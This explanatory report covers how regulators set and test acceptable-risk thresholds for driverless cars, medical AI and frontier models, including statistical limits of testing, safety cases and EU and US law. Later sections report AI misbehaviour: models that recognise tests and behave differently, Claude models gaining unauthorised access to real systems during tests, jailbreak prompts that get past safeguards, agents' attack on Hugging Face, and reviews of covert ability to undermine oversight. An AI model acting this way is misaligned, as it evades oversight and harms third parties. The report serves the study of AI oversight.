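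People may also react badly to early crashes. If human drivers killed 1,000 people a year on journeys that driverless cars could take over, releasing cars that are 10% safer would save 100 lives a year, or 500 over the five years it takes to develop cars that are 90% safer. But if crashes during those five years led to a ban that kept the better cars off the road for another five, 900 more people would die each year, or 4,500 in total. Early release would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such a ban were below 500/4,500, or about 11%.

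There is some evidence for a backlash, though not for one this large. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the American Automobile Association found that 73% of US drivers would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a few months earlier. Uber suspended its tests and later sold its self-driving unit, but other companies carried on. The later dispute over robotaxis in San Francisco also hurt one company much more than its rival (see "How have such disagreements been settled in practice?"). A regulator can reduce the danger of a backlash by starting with a small fleet and low speeds. It should be more reluctant to delay a safer car on the grounds that people might overreact, since innocent people would die during the delay.

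### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, measured how many times safer people want self-driving vehicles to be without asking them directly. They split 499 people into groups, presented them with different levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. They then compared the levels of risk at which the same share of people accepted each type of vehicle.

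Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to find them tolerable, and half of the participants wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than the current risk from traffic. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure, and 95% fewer serious crashes, which makes them about 19 times as safe. Waymo has therefore met the tolerable level but not the 100-fold reduction. Reimer, quoted by Sataua, thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand.

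Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied the causes of such demands in *How safe is safe enough?*, which reports three studies with 4,566 participants in all. One cause was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs better than a person. Another was that people tend to think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she is safer than 90% of drivers will see a car that is slightly safer than average as a step down. They found both biases hard to overcome, and concluded that advocates of driverless cars may have put too much emphasis on safety.

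When a minority of dangerous drivers causes a large share of crashes, most people have a lower crash rate than the average, so it can be reasonable to think that you are safer than average. In the invented country, careful drivers have half the average crash rate, so they would be right to refuse a car that is only slightly safer than average.

People's confidence in their own driving is a much better reason for them to refuse to buy a driverless car than for a regulator to ban it. A pedestrian cannot choose who is driving towards her, so the right comparison for her is the average driver on that road. If a driverless car is safer than that driver, other people's confidence in themselves is no reason to deny her the benefit.

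### An eye test with two targets

Medical regulators sometimes decide in advance how likely a system must be to behave correctly. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes. The software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a doctor interpreting the images.

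The test had to correctly refer more than 85% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clear more than 82.5% of other people (its specificity). Someone whose disease is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to a visit to a specialist, which is a reason to set the sensitivity target higher.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a test at these rates would miss 13 of them and refer 84 people without it. A test that only just met the targets would miss 15 and refer about 158.

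The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. A regulator that wanted to be confident that sensitivity was at least 85% would have needed a larger trial or a better test.

The trial checked the software's results against those of specialists at an independent centre, who used more detailed images to decide who had the disease. It did not compare the software with doctors. But Abràmoff and colleagues point to earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients in the usual way found only 33% to 73% of cases, so 85% was a demanding target by the standards of ordinary practice.

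For many patients, the realistic alternative was no test at all. If half of all diabetic patients never saw an eye doctor, specialists who caught 95% of the cases they saw would find fewer than 48 of every 100 cases. A test that reached everyone at the family doctor's office would find 87. The best available expert is therefore the wrong benchmark for patients who will never see one.

### Doctors with and without AI

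A newer trial tested people working with AI. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned half of more than 105,000 women to a system in which AI scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that this system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the normal system, and required 44% fewer readings.

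Finding more cancers could mean finding more that would never have caused harm. The main test was therefore how many women developed cancer between screenings, which is often a sign that the screening missed something. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer such cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to treat the new system as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so the result met their standard.

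Most Americans would want both a human and an AI tool to read medical scans, even if the tool were proven more accurate than the human. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 US adults in March 2026, 81% preferred to rely on both in that case, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. The university's Brian O'Neill saw this as a sign of low trust in AI.

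It could also be a sensible wish for a second opinion, but adding a person doesn't always help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Partnerships tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, which is the situation in Quinnipiac's question. A radiologist who overrules a more accurate tool when it is right will make care worse.

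MASAI avoided some of this problem by using the AI to decide where radiologists spend their time. The poll didn't mention waiting times or costs, and some of the 81% might change their minds if a human reading meant a three-month wait. Regulators should find out whether they would before treating the result as a demand for a human in every case.

### Good and bad reasons to ask more of machines

A hospital that wants to replace two radiologists with an AI system should compare the system with the pair. Two radiologists who each miss 10% of tumours would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were independent, and somewhat more in practice because they struggle with the same difficult scans. An AI system that misses 5% will still miss 5% if it reads each scan twice, because copies of the system share the same weaknesses.

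Scale alone is a weaker reason to expect an AI system to do better than people. A system that reads a million scans will make many more mistakes than one doctor, but it will also find many more tumours, and the break-even likelihood for each scan stays the same. Scale does lower the cost of improvement per scan. If a developer can remove a common error for £1 million and the tool reads 10 million scans, the improvement costs 10p a scan. Retraining thousands of doctors would cost far more, so it is reasonable to expect a developer to keep improving a system that already does better than people, as the British duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable would require.

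The difficulty of holding software accountable is a good reason to regulate AI differently but a poor reason to demand fewer errors. Courts can punish a drunk driver and a medical board can strike off a careless doctor, but neither can punish software. The law can make a company answerable instead. Under the British system, a regulated company will be responsible for keeping each vehicle up to standard, and the maker of IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance for its test. If victims had no one to hold responsible, making the system twice as safe would not change that for the people it still harmed.

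However, delay can also cause harm. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people. Keeping them off the road for 100 million miles until they were safer still would lead to about 310 extra injury crashes. A careful-driver standard is worth some delay if it catches faults that average crash rates miss, but requiring a car with this record to be 100 times safer than people would be very hard to justify.

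Human benchmarks work less well for general-purpose models, which do a wider range of tasks than any one person. A chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people may be replacing a doctor, a web search or nothing. It would make little sense to judge GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by asking whether the model was safer than the average hacker. The regulator would need to limit the added danger directly, because the model would not be replacing people whose risks the public had already accepted.

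## Can anyone show that a system meets the threshold?

Suppose a regulator allows a medical chatbot to give dangerous advice no more than once in a million answers. One company's chatbot does so once in 2 million answers and another's once in 10,000. Each company checks 5,000 answers. The safer chatbot will almost certainly show no failures, but the other has a 61% chance of doing the same. If both companies report no failures, the regulator cannot tell from these results which chatbot meets the limit.

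### The rule of three

How many answers would they need to check? If each answer fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* answers without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

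*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This means a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the trials without a failure. The probability that the system's failure rate is below 3/*n* may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before anyone tested the system.

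| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Expert time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 working years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 140 working years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 140,000 working years |

A chatbot can produce 3 million answers quickly, but they have to be judged, and automated graders do this faster than experts. If a grader overlooks a fifth of failures at random, only a quarter more tests are needed. But a grader that runs on the same model as the chatbot may overlook exactly the mistakes the chatbot makes, and then extra tests would not help.

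If one failure occurs in *n* trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million trials to support a rate of one in a million, instead of the 3 million needed with no failures.

### Why nobody tests for one in a billion

Confirming that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It calculates that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

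Programmers fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take another 340,000 years.

They found one exception. If a system handles only one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 16 months. A rarely used AI system might qualify if its answers are quick to check.

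Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If testers know nothing in advance about a system's failure rate and then see it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the system therefore has only an even chance of lasting a thousand more. Anyone who claims much higher reliability is relying on something other than the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that scientists can justify "relatively modest".

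Modest levels of reliability are enough for many purposes. The trial of the eye test IDx-DR, for example, was large enough to give a good idea of whether the test met its target for detecting disease. Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one useful case, and warns that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

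Cars fall in between. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

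Waymo's 271 million miles would almost meet the first requirement if nobody had died, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The company's record is much stronger evidence about serious crashes, because they are far more common than deaths. Regulators can learn a lot about rare failures from more common ones, but only if both have the same causes.

### Why clean tests are weaker evidence for AI

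The rule of three assumes that each test is an independent sample of how people will use the system, which is rarely true for AI.

People find new uses for a system after its release. A chatbot might pass 3 million tests covering every kind of request it gets today. If a tenth of next year's requests are of a new kind, on which it fails one time in 1,000, its overall failure rate will be at least one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate that the tests seemed to support.

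Tests also tend to come in clusters. Running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each produces 3 million results. But if the model handles each scenario either well every time or badly every time, the repeats add almost no information, and a clean record supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 1,000.

A new version can do worse than the old one, as GPT-5.1 did, so the old version's record doesn't automatically apply to it. If a developer released a version every month and started testing afresh each time, it would need 100,000 tests a day without a failure to support a failure rate of one in a million. It can reuse some evidence from earlier versions, but only to the extent that it has reason to think the changes didn't matter.

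Random tests are particularly bad at measuring misuse. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may occur in fewer than one in a trillion ordinary requests, yet an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. It makes more sense to pay skilled people to attack the system and record how long they take to succeed. This measures the time an attack takes rather than its probability, and that time can fall overnight if somebody publishes a prompt that works.

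The hardest problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. If it passed 3 million tests without misbehaving, only 30,000 of them would be evidence about its normal behaviour, enough to support a misbehaviour rate of at most one in 10,000. In practice, testers do not know what percentage of tests a model recognises. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, and disagreed with Anthropic mainly because evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests (METR, 2026). Anthropic now lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk assessments.

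Testers must also notice the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred during tests in which the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth, from seven months earlier. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incidents as severe.

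The first search found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last found one per 120 million. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often Claude would break into a real system if it had the chance, because it had no such chance in most of the 481 million transcripts. The wider search is still reassuring about what happened, but it relied on one Claude model to recognise the misbehaviour of others.

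### Arguments in place of test counts

When a developer cannot run enough tests, it can make a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

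In the illustration, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million per year. This is ten times stricter than the US Bureau of Reclamation's threshold for dams, and confirming it by observation would take 30 million years without such an event. The developer instead argues that the model could not cause such a disaster even if it tried, using tests of its dangerous abilities as evidence. The case also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and equip it with tools, after which the developer has to write a new case.

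Arguments of this kind can be convincing for a weak model, because a system that cannot plan a simple cyberattack is unlikely to carry out a complicated one. They are much less convincing when they have to show that a probability is extremely small, because the argument itself might be wrong. If one safety case in 100 contains a serious mistake, and systems with a mistaken safety case have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the average risk is at least one in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit in the illustration.

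According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests that it had not noticed for eleven months. A safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong throughout that time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics' concern that safety cases create false assurance. They also note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

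Causal risk models break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone will try to use an AI model for a mass attack, a 5% chance that its safeguards will fail, a 10% chance that its help will enable an attack that would otherwise have failed, and a 20% chance that the attack will then kill at least 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of one in 10,000. But if the estimates could all be too high or all be too low by a factor of three, the true risk could be anywhere from one in 810,000 to about one in 120. The total is poor evidence that a developer has met a strict limit. The risk model is more useful for choosing safeguards, because halving the chance that they fail halves the total risk whatever the other figures are.

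Some of those figures can only come from experts. If one expert puts a risk at one in ten and another at one in 10,000, their ordinary average is about 5%, while their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.3%. The choice of method could decide whether the system passes. Nobody can wait thousands of years to find out whether the second expert was right. A regulator can test experts' judgement on related events that happen often, such as attempts at misuse in the next three months, but doing well on those may not mean an expert can predict catastrophes.

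In a staged release, the developer opens the system to a small group, watches for failures and then enlarges the group, which replaces some of the guesswork with experience. But each stage justifies only a small enlargement. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, and at that rate a next stage ten times as large would produce 30 failures on average. This may be acceptable if the failures are mild and the developer can withdraw the system. But staged release cannot show that a system will avoid a failure so severe that even one would be a disaster.

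### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from very capable models is low. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That part covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable unreleased model.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report, and supported this with eight main claims. The most important is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If this is true, Anthropic's not having found severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it, but otherwise it is much weaker evidence. Anthropic also claims that known misalignment is unlikely to do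 catastrophic harm, that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that staff would probably catch many problems in time.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

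Suppose the limit is a 1% risk, and a reviewer thinks the true figure is probably about 0.1% but sees a one-in-five chance that it is above 1%. The reviewer can consistently conclude that the risk is probably acceptable and that nobody has shown that it is.

METR's reason for agreeing also will not hold for long. A developer that relies on its models' limitations has to make the argument again whenever the models improve, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5 before the review appeared. If later models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the safety case will have to rely on the parts that METR found weakest.

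The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the corresponding section of the previous report did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

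METR's greater access did not let the public check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

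Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" such claims. She considers companies' statements about losing control of AI too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Even good scores on alignment tests may only show that training has taught a model to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that other people can judge the investigators. Confidentiality will sometimes be justified, but a regulator should give less weight to a conclusion when only the developer and its chosen reviewer have seen the evidence for it.

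### How sure, and who has to prove it?

The 95% in the rule of three is a convention. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes about 700,000 clean trials at 50% confidence, 3 million at 95% and 6.9 million at 99.9%. The choice of confidence level should depend on how much harm would result from approving a bad system by chance. Going from 95% to 99.9% only slightly more than doubles the number of trials, but the extra confidence protects only against bad luck in the sample, not against a test that differs from real use.

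Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the confidence level. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and a system fails once in 2,000 tests, so the best estimate of its failure rate is half the limit. If the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the system complies, the system stays off the market, because its true failure rate could be as high as one in 420. If the regulator has to show with 95% confidence that the system does not comply, the system is allowed, because the rate could be as low as one in 39,000.

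Developers should usually bear the burden of proof for new systems that could do severe harm, since they have most of the evidence and they profit from the release. The case for this is weaker when delay is also deadly. Requiring proof that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers before allowing them on the road would delay them for years, even if they had already prevented many injuries in trials. A regulator could reasonably act on its best estimate of their safety and keep collecting data. It might also want strong evidence of danger before withdrawing a diagnostic tool from patients who have no doctor.

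A safety margin can allow for some of the uncertainty that statistics leave out. If the limit is one in 10,000 and earlier estimates for similar systems have been wrong by up to a factor of ten, the regulator can require an estimate of one in 100,000. This takes ten times as many tests without a failure and will exclude some systems that are good enough. Developers can also leave a margin in capability by adding safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level. The EU's code of practice refers to margins too (see "What thresholds do AI laws and AI companies use?"). But choosing the size of a margin requires some idea of how wrong the estimate could be. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate may have no useful relation to the real one, and any choice of margin would then be arbitrary.

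### Preparing for failures nobody can predict

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) propose another approach in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on 4 December on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They distinguish risk, where people can estimate a harm's likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where people can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, experts may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks there will be. Drawing on a guide for policymakers produced with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, the article recommends making society less vulnerable, stopping harms from spreading and keeping the ability to adapt.

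This approach works well when the same precaution helps against many dangers. Suppose a hospital group can spend £10 million on backup systems that would save £1 billion in a major cyberattack. The backups are worth buying if the chance of such an attack during their lifetime is above 1%. The group needs to believe that the chance is above 1%, but it doesn't need to know whether it is 5% or 50%, or whether the attacker would use AI. The approach therefore reduces the need for probabilities without removing it. A government with a limited budget would also need them to decide whether to protect hospitals, banks or power stations first.

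Lower vulnerability also makes a threshold easier to check. Confirming a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If better preparation reduced the harm enough to raise the acceptable failure rate to 9%, as early withdrawal did in an earlier example, roughly 30 such trials would be enough.

However, a hospital that buys backups because a developer has released a dangerous model is paying for a risk the developer created. Governments could make developers contribute, or require them to wait until the most exposed organisations have prepared. Preparation also does little against the worst cases that Jones and Bostrom considered, because nobody would be left to recover. A regulator that cannot estimate the probability of those cases still has to decide whether to let the developer go ahead.

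## What thresholds do AI laws and AI companies use?

Most AI laws require companies to keep risk at an acceptable level but let them decide what that level is. The companies mostly set limits on what their models can do, and rarely state how likely a disaster would have to be for them to withhold a model.

### High-risk systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices and tools that influence who gets a job, a university place or a public service. Under Article 9, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider (usually the developer) must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must reduce them until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds"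 chosen in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act does not set these thresholds, so the maker of a hiring tool, for example, has to choose its own maximum error rate.

The phrase "is judged" doesn't specify who judges. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains that providers will by default certify their own systems against technical standards. The maker of a hiring tool can usually approve it without outside review, but an independent body must check the AI in many medical devices.

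European standards organisations are preparing a standard for this kind of risk management. StandICT.eu, a project that supports work on standards, describes defining acceptable residual risk as a key task. Engineers on a standards committee may therefore have more influence over the threshold than the legislators who passed the Act. These engineers are well qualified to choose a testing method, but they have no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections society should tolerate.

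None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to hiring tools and other sensitive uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

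### How much risk reduction is enough?

The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. The rules for medical devices already used the same phrase, and the Commission did not let manufacturers take cost into account. The bodies that certify devices complained that they could not tell where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

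Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, in which providers would reduce risks until the remaining risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Providers would weigh that risk against the system's benefits and the cost of further safeguards, much as a court does in a negligence case, and could do so openly.

The final text is a compromise. It leaves out "reasonably" before "judged" and requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", but it covers only risks that they can "reasonably" reduce through design or by giving users information. Suppose an extra €10 million of testing would prevent one suitable applicant a year from being wrongly rejected. Under a strict reading, the provider must do the testing because it is technically feasible. The provider could reply that nobody can reasonably reduce the risk at that price, so the rule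 does not cover it. The provider's reading is more sensible, because the strict one would require more spending however small the benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also connects acceptable residual risk with the EU's principle of proportionality. Britain's test of gross disproportion would be one way to make the provider's reading stricter while still limiting what providers must spend.

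Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) raised a different objection, that the Act confuses trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) explains that the Act is meant to increase trust so that more people use AI. But a job applicant might agree that a 5% error rate is reasonable and still distrust an employer who won't explain its decision. The objection is a good reason to doubt that acceptable risk will produce trust, but it doesn't include another way to set the threshold. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would give regulators and the people affected a say in what counts as reasonable, which might help both to build trust and to set the threshold.

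Another part of the Act has since adopted the reasonableness test. On 2 December 2026 a ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Systems intended for this purpose are banned outright. Ordinary image generators that users could foreseeably misuse are allowed if they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which must match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Legislators accepted that safeguards will sometimes fail, even for a harm that almost everyone condemns, and again set no numerical threshold.

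### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). The Code requires them to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

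For each of these risks, the developer sorts models into tiers by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may go ahead only if each risk and the total risk are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

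The decision must include a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. For example, a tier might begin when a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack. If better tools typically add six steps within a few months, and past tests have missed up to four, the developer should have the safeguards for that tier ready once a model completes 22 steps.

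The Code sets neither a maximum probability of disaster nor the size of the margin, so two developers could follow it and accept very different risks. However, the Commission can challenge a developer's judgement, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

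California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). In California, the harm must come from a single incident.

These figures describe how bad a disaster would have to be, without limiting how likely it is allowed to be. California's definition refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. Adding a maximum probability, as the US Bureau of Reclamation does for dams, would turn the state definitions into risk thresholds.

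SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, as the law defines them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their framework. Because the fine applies only when a developer fails to follow its own framework, the law is much better at exposing broken promises than at limiting risk, and a developer can reduce its chance of being fined by promising less.

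Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
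- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties.

Whether a model needs approval before release could matter more than how the standard is worded. If tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, it stays off the market if it needs prior approval, but may stay on the market if the government must act to keep it off.

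If a developer were liable for all of the harm its system caused, its break-even likelihood would no longer be lower than society's. This works only for harms that the developer can afford to pay for, and it doesn't help with a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

### Negligence

Courts can already hold a company liable for failing to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this test into a formula while deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

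cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose a developer could have isolated its test computers for $1 million, and an escape would have caused $40 million of damage. If the chance of an escape was 5%, the expected loss was $2 million, and the developer should have paid for the isolation. If the chance was 1%, the expected loss was only $400,000, and skipping the isolation was not negligent. The formula assumes that the precaution would remove the whole risk. If isolation would only have halved a 5% chance, it would have prevented an expected loss of $1 million, equal to its cost.

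The Hand formula resembles Britain's duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, but without the extra weight on safety. Both tests apply to one precaution at a time. A developer that took every worthwhile precaution would pass even if the remaining risk was very high, so negligence law cannot replace a limit on total risk.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability matters because the Hand formula uses the probability of harm that a careful company would have estimated beforehand. The attack looks certain in hindsight, so a court applying the formula would need to know what OpenAI had already seen its agents do and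 what better isolation would have cost. A ruling could clarify for other developers what counts as reasonable care, but only after someone has been harmed.

### Why companies limit capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most have used capability thresholds. It is much easier to test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work than to estimate the chance that someone will use it to start an epidemic.

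Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable first, and then use that decision to choose the capability thresholds. The method has three steps, illustrated here with invented numbers:

1. Set a risk threshold. For example, a model may add at most one in 1,000 to the annual chance of a deadly biological attack.
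2. Model how the harm would happen. If ten groups attempt an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 10,000.
3. Find the capability that would have this effect. If experts think that a model which solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems would raise the chance by one in 10,000, the capability threshold is 60%.

The same calculation shows how effective the safeguards must be. If a more capable model would raise each group's chance by one in 1,000, safeguards that stop nine in ten groups would reduce the added risk to the limit.

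Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would make companies spend their safety budgets more consistently, and make it harder for them to call a risk acceptable just because they want to release the model. They acknowledge that risk estimates are unreliable and that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

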